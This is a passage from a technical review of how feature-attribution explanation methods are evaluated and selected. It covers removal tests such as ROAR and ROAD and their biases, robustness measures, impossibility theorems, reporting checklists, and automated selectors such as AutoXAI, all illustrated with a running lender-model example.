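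Yeh and colleagues prove more generally that the method with the lowest infidelity depends on which changes to the input are tested. It is the gradient for tiny changes to one feature at a time, occlusion for removing one feature at a time, and Shapley values for removing groups of features chosen at random in a particular way. Researchers must therefore decide which changes matter before they can use infidelity to rank methods.

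Yeh and colleagues tested a new method designed to minimise infidelity when square patches of an image are removed. On handwritten digits, its infidelity was 0.46, against 1.20 for SHAP and 1.88 for Integrated Gradients. The lower score was expected because the test used the same kind of change that the method was designed for.

They also tested whether low infidelity helps people. They made images in which one half showed a bird or a frog and the other half showed a caption, then trained one model that relied only on the picture and another that relied only on the caption. Sixteen people looked at explanations and guessed which half the model was using. They were right 88% of the time with the explanation that minimised infidelity, and 47% to 53% of the time with the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. However, the researchers had built the best-performing explanation from changes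 that remove exactly one half of the image, so it was tailored to this test.

For stability, Yeh and colleagues use *max-sensitivity*, the largest change in the explanation when the input moves by at most $r$:

$$\text{SENS}_{\max}(\phi, f, x, r) = \max_{\lVert y - x\rVert \le r} \lVert \phi(f,y) - \phi(f,x)\rVert$$

On the lender's model, the plain gradient gets the best possible score, zero, while gradient times input can change by up to $3r$. A method that returns the same meaningless scores for everybody also gets zero, so stability is only useful alongside a measure of faithfulness. Stability and faithfulness don't always conflict. In Yeh and colleagues' experiments, smoothing with SmoothGrad lowered both max-sensitivity and infidelity in most cases and raised neither.

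Complexity measures describe how easy an explanation is to read. A common one is the entropy of the scores' shares:

$$-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{|\phi_i|}{\sum_j |\phi_j|}$$

An explanation that gives all the weight to one feature scores 0, and one that spreads it equally over twenty features scores about 3. These scores can be misleading for images. In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) point out that common complexity measures treat every pixel separately, so a few scattered pixels count as simpler than one compact patch.

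### Inputs the model has never seen

The main objection to removal tests is that deleting features creates inputs unlike anything in the training data. If the model's confidence falls, the deleted pixels may have been important, or the grey patches that replaced them may have caused the drop.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large this effect can be. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet images with an average colour, a network's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.5%. Most of the useful information was still in the images, so most of the original drop must have come from their unfamiliar appearance.

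Their alternative, *ROAR* (remove and retrain), has four steps:

1. Compute an attribution for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring pixels, from 10% to 90% of the total, with an average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat the training five times and average the results.

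A method is better if the new network's accuracy is lower. Hooker and colleagues compared every method with a random ranking of the pixels and with a simple edge detector. Neither uses the model, so a useful attribution method should beat both.

The researchers tested the effect of retraining on a small artificial dataset in which only four of the 16 features carried information. They removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the useless ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as it would with a good ranking. With retraining, it stayed level until they began removing the informative features.

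Surprisingly, the gradient, Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad all did worse than random on three datasets of photographs. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random. One, SmoothGrad-Squared, averages the squares of the noisy scores, and the other, VarGrad, takes their variance.

ROAR tests a different model from the one the attributions explain, so these results don't establish that Integrated Gradients is worse than guessing. Suppose the lender also records each applicant's bank balance, which is nearly identical to savings, but the model uses only savings. A perfect attribution ranks savings above the balance, but once savings are removed, a retrained model can use the balance and lose almost no accuracy. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest watching for a sudden drop in accuracy once all the redundant features are removed. Later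 research found other problems with ROAR.

### The information leak and ROAD

A retrained network can learn from where pixels are missing, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) noted. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) give the example of a network that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good attribution marks the object, and ROAR then deletes the object. But the hole shows where the object was, so the retrained network can still answer correctly, and the good attribution gets a bad score.

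To measure the leak, Rong and colleagues trained a network on only the outlines of the deleted areas. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, it reached almost 80% accuracy with one of the methods, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full images.

They describe the problem with *mutual information*, $I(\cdot\,;\cdot)$, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another:

$$I(x'; C) = I(C; x' \mid M) + I(C; M) - I(C; M \mid x')$$

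$C$ is the class, $x'$ the altered image and $M$ the mask that records which pixels are missing. The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixel values, which the test is supposed to measure. The second is the information in the mask. The third can cancel the second, but it is zero if the altered image shows exactly which pixels are missing, as it does when they are all filled with the same colour.

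Rong and colleagues therefore made the holes harder to see. Their test, *ROAD* (remove and debias), replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours (1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one), plus a little noise. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, ROAD solves for all of them together as a system of linear equations.

With a single fill colour, the two removal orders gave almost uncorrelated rankings of eight methods ($-0.01$). With the new filling, the correlation rose to 0.61. Retraining also made much less difference. Rankings with and without it had a correlation of 0.84 when the most relevant features were removed first and 0.94 when the least relevant were removed first. ROAD therefore omits retraining, which cut the time for one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds. *Smaller is Better* (2025) cites ROAD's smaller distribution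 shift and reduced training as reasons for choosing it over the older tests.

ROAD's method for filling in missing pixels relies on neighbouring pixels being similar. A table of applicants has no such neighbours, so an analyst would have to predict the missing values from other columns.

### Better scores without better explanations

ROAD did not remove every bias. Song, Cha and Seo tested the effect of blurring an attribution in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, presented in revised form at a 2026 workshop). Blurring uses only the attribution scores, so it can't add information about the model, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81.

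The likely reason is the shape of the deleted area. When Song and colleagues deleted a random half of the pixels in photographs of birds, a retrained network reached 71% accuracy. When they deleted one random rectangle of the same area, accuracy fell to 28%. The picture can be reconstructed from what surrounds many scattered holes, but one large hole can hide the whole bird. Across the methods they tested, the blurriness of the attributions accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy. This may partly explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did well, since Hooker and colleagues had noticed that these methods tend to remove whole objects.

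In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) found another problem, this time with negative scores. Suppose both foxes and some cats have pointed ears, and the model treats pointed ears as evidence for a fox. ROAR deletes the ears from pictures of foxes, where their score is high, but leaves them in pictures of cats, where their score is negative. In the altered data only cats have pointed ears, so a retrained network can use them to recognise cats. The attributions are correct, but ROAR rates them poorly because the network stays accurate.

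Cai and colleagues recommend keeping the highest-scoring features and deleting the rest. They also retrain only the network's last layer, which is 100 times faster than full retraining when they use a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training rounds. On three small image datasets, Integrated Gradients ranked first and was the only one of three methods to beat random scores both when the test kept the top features and when it removed them. On a larger network of a different design, Integrated Gradients did no better than random.

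Part of their argument is circular. They take Integrated Gradients ranking first as a sign that the new test works, because theory predicts that result. But a test chosen for producing the expected ranking can't also confirm that ranking. Hooker and colleagues had also tried keeping the top pixels, and found that it barely separated the methods.

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) trains one copy of the original model a little further on inputs with random parts missing, then tests every method on that copy instead of training a new model for each. Because the random gaps don't depend on any explanation, the copy can't learn to base its predictions on a method's masks. The test deletes a random selection of the top features, and never a larger share of the input than was missing in training.

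The F-Fidelity paper checks its test by adding random errors to a good explanation method in stages, so that the correct order of the resulting versions is known. F-Fidelity recovered that order better than earlier tests on images, time series and text. This is better evidence than agreement with theory, although real methods may differ in ways that random errors don't imitate. F-Fidelity also uses a modified copy of the model, which is not quite the model the user wants to understand.

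Researchers have not agreed on any one of these corrections. *What Helps---and What Hurts* still sets patches to zero, the practice that Hooker and colleagues criticised in 2018.

### Is the method unstable, or the model?

Stability tests have a similar problem. If a tiny change to an input greatly alters the model's reasoning, a faithful attribution should change too, but that change worsens the method's max-sensitivity score. *Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025) added noise of at most 0.05 per pixel to an image and found that the model misclassified about half of the noisy copies. Comparing explanations across such copies partly measures the model's fragility.

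Kiourti and colleagues instead compare inputs that the model treats alike. Let $F_y(x)$ be the model's raw score for its predicted class $y$. The inputs similar to $x$ are

$$S = \big\{\tilde x : |F_y(x) - F_y(\tilde x)| \le \delta,\ \lVert \tilde x - x\rVert_2 \le \rho\big\}$$

where $\delta$ limits the difference in output and $\rho$ the difference in input. Their measure, *output similarity-based robustness*, is the average distance between the explanation of $x$ and the explanations of similar inputs:

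$$\text{OSR}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde x \sim S}\big[\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(\tilde x)\rVert_2\big]$$

Lower values mean greater robustness. For each image, the researchers find similar inputs by training a small generator to produce near-copies with the same prediction and a similar raw score.

The researchers trained a good and a bad model on each of three datasets. On CIFAR-10, the good model was 83.9% accurate and the bad one 56.9%. An older sensitivity measure ranked Integrated Gradients last in robustness on the good model but fourth on the bad one. The new measure ranked the methods in the same order on both models, which the researchers take as evidence that it measures the methods rather than the models.

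One would expect such a measure to give a constant order, but other things could produce one too. The formula uses raw distances, so a method with smaller scores looks more robust whichever model it explains. Inputs with the same output can also need different explanations. An applicant with an income of 0.7 and savings of 0.2 gets the same 2.3 from the lender's model as applicant A, but for different reasons. The limit $\rho$ is meant to exclude such pairs, but in practice the researchers rely on the generator to stay close to the original image. Training a generator takes about 46 seconds for a small image, so ten thousand images would take more than five days on one machine.

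Their results also confirm that robustness can't be used as a proxy for faithfulness. SmoothGrad was the second most robust method but scored lowest on a measure of faithfulness, while Integrated Gradients was less robust and more faithful.

### Toolkits and language models

Analysts rarely need to program these tests themselves. Quantus, a Python toolkit, sorts its measures into six groups, which *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025) adopts for its own review:

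- *Faithfulness* covers removal tests and infidelity.
- *Robustness* covers max-sensitivity and similar measures.
- *Localisation* checks whether high scores fall on an object that people have marked in the image.
- *Complexity* covers entropy and related measures.
- *Randomisation* checks whether the explanation changes when one scrambles the model's parameters.
- *Axiomatic* measures check properties such as completeness.

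Researchers continue to add to Quantus, which includes ROAD. For example, *Evaluate with the Inverse* (2025) added a way to estimate how well an explanation scores compared with other possible explanations.

OpenXAI, a toolkit from 2022, focuses on tabular data such as credit records. Its main faithfulness measures make small random changes to the top features, or to all the others, and record how far the prediction moves. It also measures stability and checks whether explanations are equally good for different groups of people. For linear models, it compares the explanation's scores with the model's coefficients, which favours the plain gradient over gradient times input.

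Both toolkits make it easy to produce a table of scores, but the analyst still has to choose the fill value, the number of features to remove and the size of the changes. As the infidelity example showed, changing one of these choices can reverse a ranking.

Removal tests also work on language models, with words or parts of words as the features. Zheng and colleagues describe two common ways to delete a word: replacing it with a special mask symbol or setting its internal representation to zero. Models that learn by filling in blanks are trained with the mask symbol, but most chatbots are not, so masking again produces unfamiliar inputs. The 2026 study of SHAP on a language model's internal features used removal tests inside the network.

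Results from images may not carry over to text. Song and colleagues tested their blurring only on images, and note that the bias may take a different form in text, where neighbouring words don't resemble each other the way neighbouring pixels do. A chatbot's answer also consists of many words, so the analyst has to decide whether to track the probability of one word, of the whole answer, or of some property such as whether the answer is correct. An explanation can score well on one of these and badly on another.

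## Choosing a method by the quantity it computes

On the lender's model, gradient times input gets a perfect infidelity score when the test replaces features with zero, and Shapley values get one when the test replaces features with their averages. One could look for a fairer test, or accept that the two methods compute different quantities, so no test can show that one is right and the other wrong.

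An analyst who takes the second view starts by deciding what a score should mean. For the lender, the gradient is suited to asking how a little more income would affect the prediction, while Shapley values against the average are suited to explaining a refusal. The choice is a modelling decision, like choosing between a mean and a median to describe incomes. Sarpong and Commey argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two conflicting attributions is correct. Comparing accuracy does make sense when two methods estimate the same quantity, as two sampling schemes for the same Shapley values do, because one estimate can be closer to it.

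A method's name doesn't always identify the quantity it computes. When income and savings were correlated, applicant A had two sets of Shapley values, $(-2.7, 1)$ and $(-3.675, 1.975)$. The first set is calculated without regard to the correlation and measures what happens when one value changes and the other stays fixed, which suits debugging. The second includes what each value reveals about the other, which suits questions about prediction. Sarpong and Commey describe a dispute over which kind to use. Janzing and colleagues prefer the first for almost every purpose because the second mixes up association and causation. Aas and colleagues prefer the second for risk management because the first tests the model on combinations of values that never occur.

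### Eight methods as local approximations

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight popular methods all do the same kind of thing. Each one fits a simple model to the original model in some neighbourhood of the observation:

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}}\big[\ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)\big]$$

Here $x_0$ is the observation and $\xi$ is a random change to it. The distribution of changes, $\mathcal{Z}$, defines the neighbourhood. The simple model $g$ comes from a class $\mathcal{G}$, which is the class of linear models for all eight methods. The loss $\ell$ measures how badly $g$ imitates $f$ at the changed observation. The weights of the best linear model are the attribution. The idea comes from LIME, but the other methods also fit the formula.

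| Method | Change to the observation | What the linear model imitates |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME (LIME for continuous features) | adds Gaussian noise | outputs |
| SmoothGrad | adds Gaussian noise | slopes |
| Plain gradient | adds noise that shrinks to nothing | slopes |
| Integrated Gradients | multiplies all features by one factor between 0 and 1 | slopes |
| Gradient times input | the same, with the factor close to 1 | slopes |
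| LIME | sets random features to zero, with more weight on close copies | outputs |
| Kernel SHAP | sets random features to zero, with Shapley weights | outputs |
| Occlusion | sets one feature at a time to zero | changes in output |

SmoothGrad is the easiest to derive. A linear model $g(x) = w^\top x$ has the slope $w$ everywhere, so matching slopes means minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[\lVert \nabla f(x_0 + \xi) - w\rVert^2\big]$$

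The mean of a set of vectors has the smallest average squared distance to them, so the solution is $w = \mathbb{E}_\xi[\nabla f(x_0 + \xi)]$. This is SmoothGrad, the average gradient over noisy copies of $x_0$.

For Integrated Gradients, the change multiplies every feature by a factor $\alpha$ drawn evenly between 0 and 1. The loss compares slopes with respect to each feature's multiplier instead of the feature itself. By the chain rule, the model's slope for feature $i$ is then its value times the ordinary gradient at $\alpha x_0$, and the mean of these slopes is

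$$w_i = x_{0,i} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\alpha x_0)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

This is Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero.

Methods with different losses can still give the same result. C-LIME matches outputs and SmoothGrad matches slopes, but they converge to the same attribution as the number of samples grows. Some methods, such as DeepLIFT, don't fit the formula. DeepLIFT can give different attributions to two networks that compute the same function, so it can't be an approximation of that function.

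### The no-free-lunch theorem

A linear model can't imitate a curved one everywhere. Let $d$ be the smallest worst-case error that any simple model can achieve over all inputs:

$$d(f, \mathcal{G}) = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}}\ \max_{x}\ \ell(f, g, x)$$

where $\ell(f, g, x)$ is the error at input $x$. Han and colleagues prove that however well an explanation fits in its own neighbourhood, the same observation has another neighbourhood where the explanation's largest error is at least $d$.

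To prove this, they find the input where the explanation's error is largest and use the straight line from the observation to that input as the new neighbourhood. The largest error on this line is therefore the explanation's largest error anywhere. Every simple model has a worst error of at least $d$, so the explanation's worst error on this line is also at least $d$.

For example, let $f(x) = x^2$ for $x$ between 0 and 2, and measure the error as the absolute difference. The straight line with the smallest worst-case error is $2x - 0.5$, which is never off by more than 0.5, so $d = 0.5$. The tangent at $x = 1$ is $2x - 1$. Its error is almost zero close to $x = 1$ but reaches 1 in a neighbourhood that extends to $x = 2$.

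The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. The second neighbourhood may reach far from the observation, and the explanation may fit badly at only one point in it. The theorem also doesn't imply that every method is best somewhere. If the original model is linear, $d$ is zero and the theorem rules nothing out. But it does mean that we must specify a neighbourhood before looking for the best explanation of a curved model.

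### A rule for choosing, and three experiments

Han and colleagues base their rule on the case where the theorem does not apply. If the original model is itself one of the simple models, they require that an explanation method be able to recover it. On the lender's model, methods that add noise return $(3, 1)$, the model's own weights. Methods that multiply or switch off features return $(0.3, 2)$ for applicant A, so they fail this requirement.

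Their recommendation depends on the type of data:

- For continuous features, use the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or C-LIME, or Integrated Gradients without the final multiplication by the input.
- For features that are only on or off, use LIME, Kernel SHAP or occlusion.
- For other discrete features, such as a number of children, design a new method, because none of the eight uses suitable changes.

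Within each group, the analyst still has to choose the neighbourhood that suits the problem.

One argument for the rule is that switching a continuous feature on and off can miss its effect completely. The function $\sin(\pi x)$ is zero at both $x = 1$ and $x = 0$, so occlusion gives the feature a score of zero at $x = 1$, even though the function is falling steeply there.

However, the rule assumes that the right explanation of a linear model is its weights, and other researchers prefer each weight times its feature's value. The failure is also partly a matter of units, since dividing the attributions $(0.3, 2)$ by A's feature values, $(0.1, 2)$, recovers the weights $(3, 1)$. Han and colleagues attribute the failure of Integrated Gradients and gradient times input to how these methods set up the loss, not to the multiplication by feature values.

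They ran three experiments on two datasets. One has 2,938 records of national life expectancy with 20 features, and the other has the home equity loan applications that Solunke and colleagues later used. For each dataset, they trained a linear or logistic regression and three small neural networks, then explained 100 test observations.

The first two experiments mainly check the mathematics. The first compared standard implementations of seven methods with direct solutions of the formula, and each method was closest to its own direct solution. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad formed one group and the other five methods formed a second, the same grouping that MOUNTAINEER showed. The second experiment confirmed that, on linear models, the first group recovers the weights and the second recovers the weights times the input.

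The third experiment is more relevant to the dispute over tests. Han and colleagues changed each observation's lowest-scoring features and measured how far the prediction moved, where a smaller movement is better. When they set the features to zero, the five methods in the second group did best. When they added Gaussian noise instead, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad did best. Tests on the highest-scoring features gave consistent results. The kind of change used in a test therefore largely determines which methods do best, at least on tabular data with small networks.

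### What users can't infer from SHAP and Integrated Gradients

Even if a method computes its quantity exactly, the quantity may not answer the user's question. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove this for methods that meet two conditions:

- *Completeness*: the scores add up to the model's output minus the baseline's output or average output.
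- *Linearity*: the attribution of a weighted sum of models is the same weighted sum of their attributions, $\phi(af + bg, x) = a\,\phi(f, x) + b\,\phi(g, x)$.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet both conditions. The theorem also requires a sufficiently flexible class of models, and neural networks easily qualify. Under the theorem's conditions, such attributions can be no better than random guessing for answering some questions about a model's behaviour.

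A model with one feature shows why. Completeness alone then determines the feature's score, which must equal $f(x)$ minus the average output over the baseline. Suppose an applicant has an income of 1, and the baseline consists of two applicants with incomes of 0 and 2. Three models give the following outputs.

| Income | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 2 |
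| 1 (the applicant) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.1 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Attribution for income | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The attribution is $2 - 1 = 1$ in every case, but a small increase in income raises the applicant's output in model 1, lowers it in model 2 and doesn't change it in model 3. The attribution depends only on the outputs at incomes 0, 1 and 2, so the outputs between those incomes can vary freely without changing it. The argument also applies to larger models by linearity, because adding a function of income alone to a model adds that function's attribution to the income attribution.

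Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's inference as a hypothesis test. Suppose a user who sees only the score has to decide whether more income would help. The user can't tell models 1 and 2 apart, so any decision rule must answer "yes" with the same probability $p$ for both. The rule is then right about model 1 with probability $p$ and about model 2 with probability $1 - p$, which is no better than guessing "yes" with probability $p$ without seeing the score.

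A positive score therefore doesn't mean that increasing the feature would increase the output, a large score doesn't mean that the model is sensitive to small changes, and a score of zero doesn't mean that the feature has no effect. On the lender's model, an applicant with exactly average income gets a Shapley value of zero for income, although each extra unit of income would add 3 points. In the ring that Bhattacharjee and colleagues constructed, a feature matters even though its score is zero across the whole dataset.

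These worst-case results show that misleading models exist, not that every trained model is misleading. But in experiments, Bilodeau and colleagues found that the theorem applies to neural networks trained on real data.

### What the theorem leaves possible

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover the plain gradient, because the gradient doesn't satisfy completeness. In the example, the gradient is 3, -3 and 0 for the three models, which correctly describes the effect of a tiny change in income. It doesn't reliably predict the effect of a large change, since raising the income from 1 to 2 leaves all three outputs at 2.

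Complete and linear methods also remain informative if the model is simple enough. In the lender's model, applicant A's income score is $-2.7$ and A's income is 0.9 below average, so dividing $-2.7$ by $-0.9$ recovers the slope of 3. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) similarly concludes that a single explanation reveals nothing about a complex model unless one also assumes that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable nearby.

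The most direct alternative is to vary the relevant feature, run the model many times and look at the results. Bilodeau and colleagues say that understanding a model isn't well defined without a concrete task, such as finding out how income affects the predicted probability of default or whether an image classifier relies on a watermark. They prove that this brute-force approach can outperform SHAP and Integrated Gradients on such tasks. However, each question about each applicant needs separate runs of the model, so the number of runs grows with the size of the dataset.

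The theorem is about what follows when a method satisfies completeness and linearity, as SHAP and Integrated Gradients do. Other papers have described it inaccurately. For example, Sarpong and Commey summarise it in one place as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, which makes disagreement between methods unavoidable. But the theorem isn't about disagreement. In the one-feature example, all complete methods with the same baseline agree exactly, and the user can't learn from any of them whether more income would help.

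*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) says the theorem offers no clear suggestion of what to do next, but this overlooks the result on repeated evaluations. The paper also proves a different impossibility result, which shows that scores for single features can fail on very simple functions with just one group of correlated features, whereas Bilodeau and colleagues rely on complex models. It proposes scoring groups of features together instead.

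### Five choices, a protocol and a checklist

If methods compute different quantities, anyone who publishes an attribution has to say which quantity it is. Sarpong and Commey identify five choices that define a method.

| Choice | What it settles | Methods it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | what it means for a feature to be absent | SHAP |
| Reference | what the observation is compared with | Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT |
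| Path | the route from the reference to the observation | Integrated Gradients |
| Perturbation distribution | which nearby inputs count as local | LIME, occlusion |
| Conservation rule | what quantity passes back through the network | DeepLIFT |

They conclude that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share the first four choices, and otherwise reflects those choices. This warning is useful but too strong as a general principle. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients from zero use different neighbourhoods, yet they always agree on a linear model without an intercept. If they disagree, and numerical error isn't the cause, the model isn't linear.

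To investigate a disagreement, Sarpong and Commey propose four steps:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output and use the same features.
2. Compare their value functions and baselines.
3. Measure each method's approximation error against a run with more samples or steps.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the first three steps don't account for it.

For applicant A, gradient times input gives $(0.3, 2)$ and Shapley values give $(-2.7, 1)$. The second step shows that the two methods use different baselines, and recomputing the Shapley values with a baseline of zero also gives $(0.3, 2)$. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 3)$, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values explain the same output from the same baseline of zero, and both are exact, but they still split the credit differently. None of the four steps resolves this disagreement, which arises because Integrated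 Gradients follows a straight path from the baseline, while Shapley values add whole features one at a time.

Sarpong and Commey also propose that studies report ten items:

1. the model and the output to be explained, such as a probability or a raw score
2. what counts as a feature, and any rescaling or smoothing of the scores before display
3. the baseline
4. the value function or perturbation distribution
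5. the path or sampling scheme
6. which axioms the method satisfies, such as completeness
7. the number of samples or steps, the random seeds and the remaining uncertainty
8. the result of at least one randomisation test, which scrambles the model's parameters or the training labels
9. at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability
10. the known failures that are likely in this setting

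In their sample report for a credit model, for instance, the last item includes a warning that income and the debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71, so the chosen form of SHAP understates their joint effect. The checklist would let a reader see when two studies measured different things, but it doesn't help an analyst choose what to measure. It is also a proposal rather than an agreed standard.

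### The case for testing anyway

Researchers who rely on tests can reply that defining a quantity doesn't guarantee a good estimate of it. Sarpong and Commey give the example of $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$ at $x = 1$ with a baseline of zero, where the exact Integrated Gradients score is 0.993. Software has to approximate the integral with a sum. Using the slope at the end of each step, the sum is only 0.77 with ten equal steps and 0.97 with 100. An analyst who knows the formula but never checks the total wouldn't notice the error.

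Software can also compute a slightly different quantity from the one in the theory. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) notes that the interventional mode of the SHAP package uses an approximation that doesn't exactly match the causal definition of Janzing and colleagues. Some methods have no clear target quantity. Sarpong and Commey report that guided backpropagation produces much the same images after the network's weights are replaced with random numbers, a fault that was found by testing.

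Testing is compatible with choosing by quantity if the analyst chooses the quantity first. Once the lender has decided to use Shapley values against the average applicant, a test can show which algorithm estimates them best. The third step of Sarpong and Commey's protocol, which measures approximation error, is such a test, so they accept this part of the reply.

The other part of the reply is that users may not need the quantity a method computes. *Explainable AI needs formalization* points out that SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and the plain gradient can all give importance to *suppressor variables*, which have no statistical association with the outcome. Suppose recorded income is a person's regular earnings plus a one-off bonus, the bonus also has its own column, and only regular earnings affect repayment. The best model subtracts the bonus from the income, so the bonus gets a weight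 of $-1$. This correctly describes the model, but someone who uses the attribution to learn about borrowers might conclude that people with large bonuses are less likely to repay, even though the bonus is unrelated to repayment.

*Signal or noise?* tested attribution methods on networks that classify electrocardiograms. Attributions for networks trained from different random starting points had an average correlation of only 0.52. Some of the disagreement may reflect real differences between the networks, since equally good networks can work differently, but it makes the attributions a poor guide to which features of a heartbeat matter in general. The heatmaps were also too vague. If one highlights the T-wave, a part of each heartbeat's trace, the reason could be the wave's height, shape or timing. A cardiologist can't tell which from the scores, even if their formula is precisely defined.

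## Choosing a method for one problem and its users

A lender choosing an attribution method has one model, one set of applicants and a known audience, such as its loan officers. It can compare a few methods on its own data and keep the one that serves that audience best, without knowing which method is best in general. A hospital with a different model would run its own comparison and might choose another method.

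Many people choose less carefully. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for firmer foundations in explainability research, includes a survey of 43 people. Of these, 46.5% had picked a method because it was popular, 27.9% had been unsure how to set a method's parameters, and 20.9% hadn't known which method to choose. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), which compares attribution methods on tabular data, warns that choosing by reputation can produce explanations that sound plausible but are inaccurate. Such explanations can do harm when people use them to contest a decision.

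### AutoXAI

Cugny, Aligon and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Choose You?*, proposed AutoXAI, a program that searches for a suitable method and its settings. It has four steps:

1. The user picks a question from a list, such as why the model made a certain prediction, and a format for the answer, such as feature scores. AutoXAI keeps only the methods and metrics that fit.
2. The user gives each desired quality a weight. The default is 1, and 0 means that the quality doesn't matter.
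3. For each method, the program tries some settings, generates explanations and scores them. It then uses the scores so far to predict which settings are worth trying next, a technique called Bayesian optimisation.
4. After a fixed number of rounds, AutoXAI ranks all the combinations of method and settings.

The score for method $e$ with settings $h$ is a weighted sum:

$$A(e, h) = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{q=1}^{c} w_q\, s_q\big(m_q(e, h)\big)$$

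Here $c$ is the number of metrics, $m_q$ is the result on metric $q$, $w_q$ is the user's weight, and $s_q$ rescales the results so that no metric dominates because of its units.

The weights can determine which method ranks first, for example when method A scores 0.80 on faithfulness and 0.50 on stability, while method B scores 0.70 and 0.75.

| Weight on faithfulness | Weight on stability | Method A | Method B |
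|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.725 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

Method A wins once faithfulness has more than about 71% of the weight. Rescaling the scores can change the winner in the same way. If we divided both stability scores by four, A would win by 0.46 to 0.44 even with equal weights.

Cugny and colleagues illustrate AutoXAI with an invented physician who wants to know why a neural network predicts a certain course of diabetes for a patient. The data cover 442 patients and ten features. The physician weights faithfulness at 2, stability at 1 (because blood measurements are noisy) and brevity at 0.5. AutoXAI measures faithfulness by infidelity, stability by how sharply the explanation changes near the observation, and brevity by the number of features shown. It compared LIME with Kernel SHAP over 25 rounds. In this extract from the results, higher is better in every score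 column.

| Method | Features shown | Stability | Faithfulness | Brevity | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1 | 0.727 | 0.833 | 1.351 | 1.023 |
| LIME | 3 | 0.703 | 0.991 | 0.745 | 1.019 |
| LIME | 5 | 0.682 | 1.068 | 0.139 | 0.963 |
| Kernel SHAP | 1 | 0.310 | -0.924 | 1.351 | -0.287 |
| Kernel SHAP | 3 | -0.319 | -0.975 | 0.745 | -0.633 |
| Kernel SHAP | 5 | 0.014 | -1.000 | 0.139 | -0.639 |

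LIME is more stable and more faithful than Kernel SHAP at every length, so it is the better choice here whatever the weights. The best length, however, depends on how much weight brevity gets. If the physician had given it 0.45 instead of 0.5, the version with three features would have come first, and below about 0.22 the version with five features would have. Few people could say whether their own weight for brevity is 0.45 or 0.5. Cugny and colleagues sensibly suggest looking at explanations of several lengths before deciding.

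The large gap in faithfulness may come from the metric, though Cugny and colleagues suggest that the network makes little use of relationships between features, or doesn't use them in the way Kernel SHAP detects. They used the form of infidelity meant for slopes, which Shapley values can fail even when they are exactly right. On the lender's model, for example, reading applicant A's Shapley value of $-2.7$ for income as a slope would wrongly imply that a little more income lowers the score. An automatic search can't correct for a metric that suits one of the candidate methods better.

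On a second diabetes dataset, LIME came first again, but only by 1.412 to 1.282, and Kernel SHAP did better when both methods showed five features.

Searching over settings requires many evaluations, so AutoXAI stops a test once the average score settles and reuses earlier calculations. On a laptop, these shortcuts cut the time to measure LIME's stability from 488 seconds to 1.2, with little change in the score. An analyst could also add other criteria, such as Hill and colleagues' preference for more global methods. Cugny and colleagues left trials with real users for future work.

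### Selectors that learn

Users can't easily put numbers on their priorities, so *AlignXAI*, a 2026 poster by Amare from the University of Tartu, presents a newer program that infers the numbers from their choices. The program generates 18 explanations of each prediction by running LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a causal version of SHAP with different settings. It discards any explanation that another one matches or beats on every metric. The user then picks the better explanation in pairs of the remaining ones, and a ranking algorithm learns from these choices which qualities the user cares about.

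Amare compared AlignXAI with AutoXAI on three datasets and four types of model, checking how well each program's ranking of explanations matched the user's. When both used all the metrics, AlignXAI did better in all 36 comparisons. For a decision tree trained on criminal justice data, for example, its correlation with the user's ranking of the top three explanations was 0.84, against 0.37 for AutoXAI. With only three metrics, AlignXAI still did better in nearly every comparison.

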